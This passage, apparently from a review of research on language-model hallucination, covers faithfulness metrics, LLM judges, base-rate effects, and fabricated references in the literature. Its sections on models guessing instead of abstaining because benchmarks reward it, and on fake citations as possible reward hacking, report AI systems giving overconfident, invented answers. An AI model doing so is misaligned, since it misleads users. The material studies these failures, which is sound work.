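The abstract supports the first six of the seven claims, so the score is 6/7, or 86%. The same summary scored 0.66 on SummaC and would fail under a strict rule that one false claim makes a summary unfaithful. The 86% seems too high for a summary that nearly triples the main result. FActScore counts all claims equally, so a wrong effect size lowers the score no more than a wrong age group does. A model can also raise its score by adding safe claims about the trial's design.

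This equal weighting is one of three assumptions that Min and colleagues state. The other two are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats all three. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions fairly well. A collection of medical trials does not fit them well, because trials of one drug often disagree and experts argue about what a trial supports.

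The score also doesn't count omissions. A summary with only one supported sentence can get 100%, and *TrueBrief* (2026) found that faithfulness fell as summaries got longer. To correct for this, it averaged faithfulness with a separate completeness score, but the average again doesn't show which of the two was low.

People originally checked the claims by hand, at about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated the checking and reported an error below 2% in a model's overall score. False alarms and missed errors can cancel out in that score, so more than 2% of the verdicts on single claims may be wrong.

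### Three questions about a citation

A faithfulness score takes for granted that everyone knows which source to check. An answer with references has to pass further tests, and they can give quite different results. Suppose an assistant writes four statements about tavorine:

| Statement | Citation | Does the work exist? | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavorine lowers systolic pressure in adults with type 2 diabetes | The tavorine trial | Yes | Yes |
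| High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke | The tavorine trial | Yes | No |
| Side effects were mild | None | – | – |
| Chemists first made the drug in 1998 | An invented paper | No | No |

Two of the three citations lead to a real paper. A program can check this by looking up titles and authors in a database, without analyzing the statements. Only one of the three supports its statement, so citation precision, the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to, is 33%. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Here it is 25%, because the uncited statement counts as unsupported. ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, uses similar measures, with extra rules for statements that cite several passages.

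Precision and recall reward different behaviour. An assistant that cites only its safest sentence can get perfect precision but very low recall, while one that attaches five papers to every sentence may get high recall but low precision. Neither measures whether an uncited statement is true, and both depend on a person or a program to decide what counts as support. If an entailment classifier decides, its errors affect the scores.

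The presence of citations is weak evidence of accuracy. Min and colleagues found little correlation between the two in biographies written by PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web.

### Language models as judges

Most recent tests use a large language model to check answers. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits an answer into claims, decides whether each is supported, and reports one minus the supported share as the hallucination score. FActScore uses the same arithmetic with a different checker. The score also depends on the judge's instructions. HalluScan's judge assesses claims against the given context "and general knowledge", so it can accept true claims that the context doesn't support. A judge limited to the context would count them as hallucinations.

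In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain their verdict on a news summary and then copy out the first unsupported words, or write "none". On 235 summaries, about half of them unfaithful, the two models matched the human labels 86% and 88% of the time. On a second set of 1,600, they matched 89% and 87% of the time. The second pair of figures is less impressive than it looks, because only 18.4% of those summaries were unfaithful and a judge that always answered "none" would have scored 82%.

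Some of the disagreements probably came from wrong labels. Two adjudicators reviewed cases in which at least one model disagreed with the label. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on the first set and 87% on the second. These shares may well be too high, because both adjudicators had co-written the paper and had read the models' explanations before deciding.

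*Averaging Bias* gives a reason to distrust the human labels that has nothing to do with persuasive explanations. It had five models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then combined each model's verdicts in two ways. The strict method, which is most benchmarks' stated rule, fails a summary if any sentence fails, while the lenient method averages the verdicts. On two of four benchmarks, the average matched the human labels better for all five judges. On HaluEval, the largest, the best judge's scores had a correlation with the labels of 0.47 using the average and 0.39 using the strict rule. On the other two benchmarks, the average did better for only three of the five judges.

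People often seem to pass a summary that is only mostly right, so ranking judges by their agreement with these people's labels favours lenient judges over careful ones.

The judges themselves make many mistakes. An annotator checked 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on as many as 29%. Under the strict rule, a judge with an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each faithful sentence would fail 65% of faithful ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

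Judges also err in different directions. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested models on short hotel descriptions and found that some systematically marked too many errors and others too few. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark by Lin, Yao and colleagues, found the same pattern on much harder material, peer reviews of scientific papers.

Lin and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model insert errors into real reviews from two machine-learning conferences, such as a changed number or a method credited to the wrong source. A detector with access to text from the paper must then classify whether a review or a single sentence contains an error. The Matthews coefficient in the table is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the truth, with 0 for chance.

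| Detector | Accuracy on sentences | Matthews coefficient | Accuracy on whole reviews | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 64% | 0.26 | 51% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 79% | 0.54 | 63% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 80% | 0.56 | 58% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on HalluPeer | 94% | 0.87 | 90% | 0.81 |

Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open did no better than chance on whole reviews. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the reviews with inserted errors, but 45% of the reviews it flagged had none. Llama-3.3-70B caught only 22%. Reviews are difficult to judge because they mix factual claims with opinions, and the evidence for one claim may be in several parts of a long paper. An AI assistant's comparisons of scientific papers are difficult to judge for much the same reasons, so a judge's accuracy on short news summaries is probably a poor guide to its accuracy on these comparisons.

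The fine-tuned model's results look excellent, but it had trained on errors made in the same artificial way as those in the test. The results held up when other models inserted the errors, but not when the errors were real.

### When errors are rare

Two experts checked 1,161 real reviews against the reviewed papers and found hallucinations in 20 (1.7%). Lin and colleagues then ran their detectors on the same reviews. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

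| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of reviews flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 1.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 23.4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 30.7% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 34.1% | 5% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found every error. Yet anyone who used its flags as a measurement would report hallucinations in 23% of reviews, about fourteen times the true rate. The reason is simple arithmetic. If p is the true rate, t the share of errors that a judge catches and f the share of clean texts that it wrongly flags, then:

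reported rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Here the share of texts correctly flagged, p × t, is 1.7%, and the share wrongly flagged, (1 − p) × f, is 21.7%. When errors are rare, nearly all the texts are clean, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. In a separate check of 200 flags from a larger set of reviews, only 11 were genuine hallucinations. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper itself.

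Lin and colleagues present their detector as a first filter, and it is useful for that because a person would have to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Claude Opus 4.7 would be better for estimating a rate. Its estimate was exactly right, but partly by luck, because its three false alarms cancelled its three misses. The figures for how many errors each detector catches are also rough, because there were only 20 real errors.

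False alarms also shrink the differences between models. Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of clean summaries. A model that hallucinates in 2% of its summaries will get a reported rate of 11.6%, and one that hallucinates twice as often will get 13.2%.

Solving the equation for p corrects the reported rate, but a small error in f can change the result substantially. For the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, the corrected rate is 1.7% with f at 22.1%, but it would be 3.0% if f had been estimated at 21.1%.

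The same reasoning limits how wrong Vectara's lowest figure can be. Its detector flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 3.4% of that model's faithful ones. This limit applies only to that model, so it does not show whether the detector penalises stronger models for sound inferences. To find out, people would have to check samples of both flagged and passed summaries from each model. Elicit has checked its own detector by hand, but most published rates come without such a check.

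## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

When an AI research assistant cannot find a study's number of participants and reports 200, it is guessing, even if its prompt lets it say that it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, attributes such guesses to two stages of training. In pretraining, some errors follow from the statistics of the task, even if every sentence in the training text is true. In post-training, developers train the model further to make it more accurate and useful, but most of the tests they use to judge the result give a guess a higher expected score than saying it does not know.

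### True training text, false output

A model would never state a falsehood if it always replied "I don't know" or only recited true sentences from its training data. A proof that pretrained models make errors therefore has to show why pretraining doesn't produce models like these. Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing the task of generating a valid text with the task of recognising one.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). The training text contains only valid ones. In the recognition task, half of the test items come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two error rates are then related as follows:

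err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is how often it gets the recognition task wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

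Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below that, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

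The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. A false text above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the recognition test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. A valid text below the threshold has received too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the texts below the threshold together still have the right total probability, and since the valid ones can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, the rest must fall on errors.

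A model that always says "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Pretraining tends to reduce δ, because if a model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities would lower its training loss. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

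### Facts that appear only once

The recognition task is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling or the phrasing of trial abstracts. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and the number of participants in one trial cannot be worked out from the numbers in others.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, had earlier shown that calibrated models must make up some arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. How often they do so depends on how many facts the training data missed, which we can estimate with a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may get those particular birthdays right, having memorised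 them, but their share indicates how many others it never encountered.

The 20% is also an approximation. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates per question and perfect calibration, the bound gives a minimum error rate of about 19% for a billion examples, but only 7.7% for a million.

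The 2025 version also fixes a problem in the earlier work. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the earlier framework does not define truth separately from the training distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that is not in Wikipedia. Even a correct dose would count as a hallucination if it came from a paper outside the training data. In Kalai and colleagues' version, valid texts can include true statements that are missing from the training data. It also covers prompts and "I don't know" replies, which the earlier version left out.

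The argument from rare facts does not fully explain why research assistants hallucinate. A published paper usually appears in several places, such as its author's website and other papers' reference lists, so few papers should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles compared with a database. The argument also does not explain why an assistant reports the pilot study's 11 mmHg when the trial's 4 mmHg is in its prompt. That error is closer to another of their examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons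 before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right.

### Exams without a penalty for wrong answers

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01.

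Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often and made far fewer errors, but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

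Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The question tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score of answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose someone asks what daily dose of tavorine a trial tested, and the model assigns a 60% probability to 10 mg.

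| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of answering "10 mg" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should use such penalties, not just specialised tests of hallucination. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does can each be right for some purpose.

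For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple method for reducing hallucination appears worthwhile. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows results as percentages of questions, using prompts that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

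| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy by seven points. Most users would probably accept that trade, but it would hurt the model on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the check raised every model's score, including GPT-5's, which rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

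The check also appeared to help when the stated penalty was zero, but this result is weaker evidence because it came from a different technique. Abstaining makes no sense under that rule, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were still much too confident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

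### Objections to the theory and the remedy

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim, made by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable in language models. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinate. They are correct, but such a program would be nearly useless as a research assistant. It matters more how many correct answers a model must give up to avoid the wrong ones, and the table above shows that this differs a good deal between models.

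Even if better models with web search get nearly everything right, as some hope, they will still face questions whose answers no one could find. For example, a trial's dropout rate may never have been published. If a search finds nothing and the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, guessing is still the best strategy.

Stating the penalty for errors makes a test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt includes a scoring rule and guess when it doesn't. The proposed scoring is also crude, because it sorts answers into right, wrong and abstained, with no separate category for a hedged answer. If a researcher asks for a dose, "Probably 10 mg, but the abstract doesn't say" is more useful than a bare refusal.

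Penalties for wrong answers suit some tasks better than others. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to SWE-bench, where models write software patches and tests show whether the patches work. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, agrees that grading without penalties encourages guessing, but thinks attempts are useful in coding even when they might fail. This seems right when a test catches a bad patch before anyone uses it, but there is usually no such test to catch an invented dose in a summary.

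The argument is weakest where it links benchmarks to actual models. Companies plausibly choose training methods and models partly by their accuracy on leaderboards, but the SimpleQA experiment doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from such choices. It shows only that accuracy would count against one way of reducing errors. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's own post about the research, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The case for changing the scoring doesn't depend on this link, because a score that ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini is misleading however much guessing it causes.

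### Familiar names and suppressed refusals

Incentives explain why training might favour guessing, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features, each active for particular kinds of input. Some features were active when the model recognised a name, and others when it did not. The same features did this for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

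When the researchers artificially activated the feature for unknown entities, the chat version of the model refused questions about known entities, and activating the feature for known entities made it invent facts about unknown ones. They had found these features in the pretrained model, before any chat training, which suggests that the model already distinguished known from unknown entities and that post-training taught it to use this distinction to refuse questions.

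*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active unless features for a known entity suppress it. It answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

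This mechanism goes wrong when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. According to Anthropic, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model had no answer ready. If so, a drug that appears in hundreds of papers may be riskier to ask about than one that appears in none. A model may answer a question about an obscure tavorine trial because it recognises the drug's name from other papers.

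An experiment on more recent models fits this account. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used the same question templates to ask models about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones (the obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations). The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a guess about an obscure item has a chance of being right because the item, unlike an invented one, has left some trace in the training data. They did not examine the models' internal features, so the experiment cannot confirm that the mechanism is the same.

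A test that uses only invented names makes models look more reliable than they are in practice, because researchers mostly ask about real papers that few people have cited.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward instead of the benchmark. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues object to. Damani and colleagues had the model also state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, and used this reward:

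reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalizes the gap between the reported confidence and the outcome. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about the dose. If it reports a confidence of 1, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it reports 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, so the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. For any probability p of being right, reporting q = p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p².

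The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was about the same. On tasks outside the training data, ordinary training made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it.

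This training does not teach a model to abstain. Since p² is never negative and grows with p, the model still scores best by giving its best available answer and stating its confidence honestly. For a research assistant, this may be more useful than a refusal, because the software can hide or mark every answer below a confidence threshold that the user chooses. But the model was small, and the training needed questions with known answers. The method would be harder to apply to summaries, because it is much harder to say what the correct answer is for a claim such as "side effects were mild".

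### What current models do when they do not know

Artificial Analysis scores models roughly as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and science. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions neither add nor subtract points. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

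Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before without having got worse. It defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that refused every question would score 0%, while one that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would score 100%.

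Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The most accurate model is Claude Fable 5.1, which answers 68% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, against 46 for Fable 5.1. These figures are enough to work out roughly what each of the last two models does with 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
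|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These last two scores assume that each model would still answer the same questions, which it might not if the prompt stated the penalty.

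Scores on Artificial Analysis's public and private questions are almost identical across 86 models (a correlation of 0.991), so developers don't seem to have trained their models on the public ones. But the benchmark tests recall, so it doesn't show whether a model will abstain when given a paper that lacks the answer.

HalluHard comes closer to a research assistant's work, because its main test requires long answers with citations. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, and every question outside coding requires citations for factual claims. The research questions come from paper abstracts, half from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A model judge then picks out cited claims, searches for the cited work online, and reads its full text where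 it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited work does not exist or does not support it.

Fan and colleagues report these hallucination rates, which are percentages of claims, or of whole responses for coding:

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
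| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Newer models have replaced both of these. The rates without search are high partly because the task unreasonably requires a model to cite papers in detail from memory. A careful person would decline, but these models mostly tried anyway. In a separate comparison, they abstained much more often on short questions than in long answers.

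More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. For Opus 4.5, the rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more references, which gives a model more chances to be wrong. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

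Search helped most in getting models to cite works that exist. On the research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the cited work did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited the real SimpleQA paper, which requires answers that do not change over time.

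These shares are approximate. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was right, but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on support, and they needed around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. Some of the unsupported claims probably arose because the models could not open PDFs directly from their search results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have cited papers whose full text they had never read.

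## References to papers that do not exist

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. In an early test in 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write brief literature reviews and searched for all 636 works the reviews cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Fabricated references are the easiest kind of hallucination to prove, because anyone can search for the title, yet thousands have since appeared in published papers.

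### Why an invented reference looks right

References follow a rigid pattern of authors, title, journal, year and pages. A language model learns this pattern from a huge number of examples, along with what tends to go in each place. If someone asks for a trial of tavorine and the model remembers none, it can still write:

> Lindqvist A, Okafor J, Marsh P. Effect of tavorine on blood pressure in adults with type 2 diabetes: a randomised trial. *Diabetes Care* 2019;42:1187–94.

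The title is a likely one for such a trial, *Diabetes Care* is a real journal that publishes diabetes trials, and its volume 42 appeared in 2019. The model predicts each piece of the reference from the ones before it, and nothing in this process requires the pieces to belong to the same paper.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models got each part of a reference right. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The models had to give the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The identifier could be a PubMed number, which leads to a record in the main index of biomedical papers, or a DOI, which publishers use in all fields.

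In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four databases. Another 30.9% were verifiable, meaning the title was real and an identifier led to that paper. In 12.0% the title was real but no identifier led to it, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined.

Even the verifiable references often contained errors. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Usually the model gave the right first author and made up the others. One likely reason is that papers often name only the first author when discussing a study, so that name appears with the topic far more often than the others in the model's training data.

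| Model | Verifiable references (% of responses) | Correct author list (% of verifiable references) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4 | 21.6 |

The two Claude models recalled real papers about equally often, but one was much better at recalling who wrote them. So a model can reliably name real papers and still get most of their author lists wrong.

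Identifiers are even harder for a model to get right, because their digits follow no pattern it could learn. One model gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. PubMed numbers are assigned in sequence, so an invented one will often lead to a real paper, and a reader who only checks that the link works will miss the error.

Invented references also tend to name prominent researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined apparently invented references in published papers and preprints. Where the authors' names matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. One would expect this from a text predictor, since famous names are more likely to come next. Famous names also make the references more convincing to an expert.

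### What happens when a prompt asks for references

Models invent references more readily when a prompt asks for them, as a research assistant's prompt normally does. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave 900 questions on law, medicine and computing-related science to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. A third of the questions called for well-known works and a third for real but rarely cited ones. The last third had no correct reference, so any reference a model gave was invented.

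Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi then changed only the prompt for each model. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but slightly lowered it in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Part of the increase could have come from longer answers, so Naboulsi also asked for longer answers without mentioning citations. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for longer answers did, or by 12.6 points more in the preregistered analysis.

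Naboulsi's explanation is that training may reward answers for looking well sourced, much as Kalai and colleagues theorize that it may reward guessing. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the works existed, gave the post-trained models' answers higher scores 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more references. But this doesn't show that real training rewards had the same effect. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that is asked for references supplies something that looks like references. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and its models were fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

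### Three audits, two units

Three large audits published in 2026 looked for fabricated references in the scientific literature. Topaz's group at Columbia University ran two, one of biomedical papers for *The Lancet* and one of science and engineering papers for *PNAS*, and Zhao and colleagues ran the third. The figures for the *Lancet* audit come from Tay, and those for the *PNAS* audit come from a Columbia press release printed in Business News This Week (2026).

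| | *Lancet* audit | *PNAS* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | About 2.5 million in PubMed Central | 500,000 in science, engineering and computing | 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central |
| References | 97.1 million with a PubMed number | 21.6 million with a DOI | 111 million, with or without an identifier |
| What it counts | Individual fabricated references | Individual fabricated references | The rise in unmatched references since ChatGPT |
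| Result | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | 1,135 references in 619 papers | About 146,932 references in 2025 |

The Columbia audits report results in two units that are easy to confuse. If one paper in a batch of 10,000 contains 18 fabricated references and the rest have none, the rate is 1 affected paper per 10,000 but 18 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. This is not far-fetched, because the *Lancet* audit found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The first two rows below count affected papers, and the last counts references. (The values in the first row convert figures that Tay gives in the form "1 in 458".)

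| Rate per 10,000 papers | 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected papers, biomedicine | 3.5 | 21.8 | 36.1 |
| Affected papers, science and engineering | 6.3 | 15.4 | 23.0 |
| Fabricated references, biomedicine | about 4 | 51.3 (last quarter) | – |

In early 2026, the rate of affected papers is about 1.6 times as high in biomedicine as in science and engineering. Comparing the 51.3 for biomedicine with the 23.0 for science and engineering would make the problem seem more than twice as bad in biomedicine.

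According to the press release, two experts reviewed 400 of the references the *PNAS* detector had flagged and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. At that rate, about 160 of the 1,135 flagged references were false alarms, or roughly 3 per 10,000 papers. If these were spread evenly over the period, they could account for up to half of the affected papers in 2023 but only about a seventh in early 2026, so the real increase may have been steeper than reported. The review doesn't measure how many fabricated references the detector missed. The detector ignored every reference without a DOI, and references invented by a model may well lack one.

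Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. They searched for every title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which brought the unmatched share down to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. Some real references always remain unmatched, for example because of formatting errors. The researchers therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline:

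estimated fabricated references = number of references × (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before ChatGPT)

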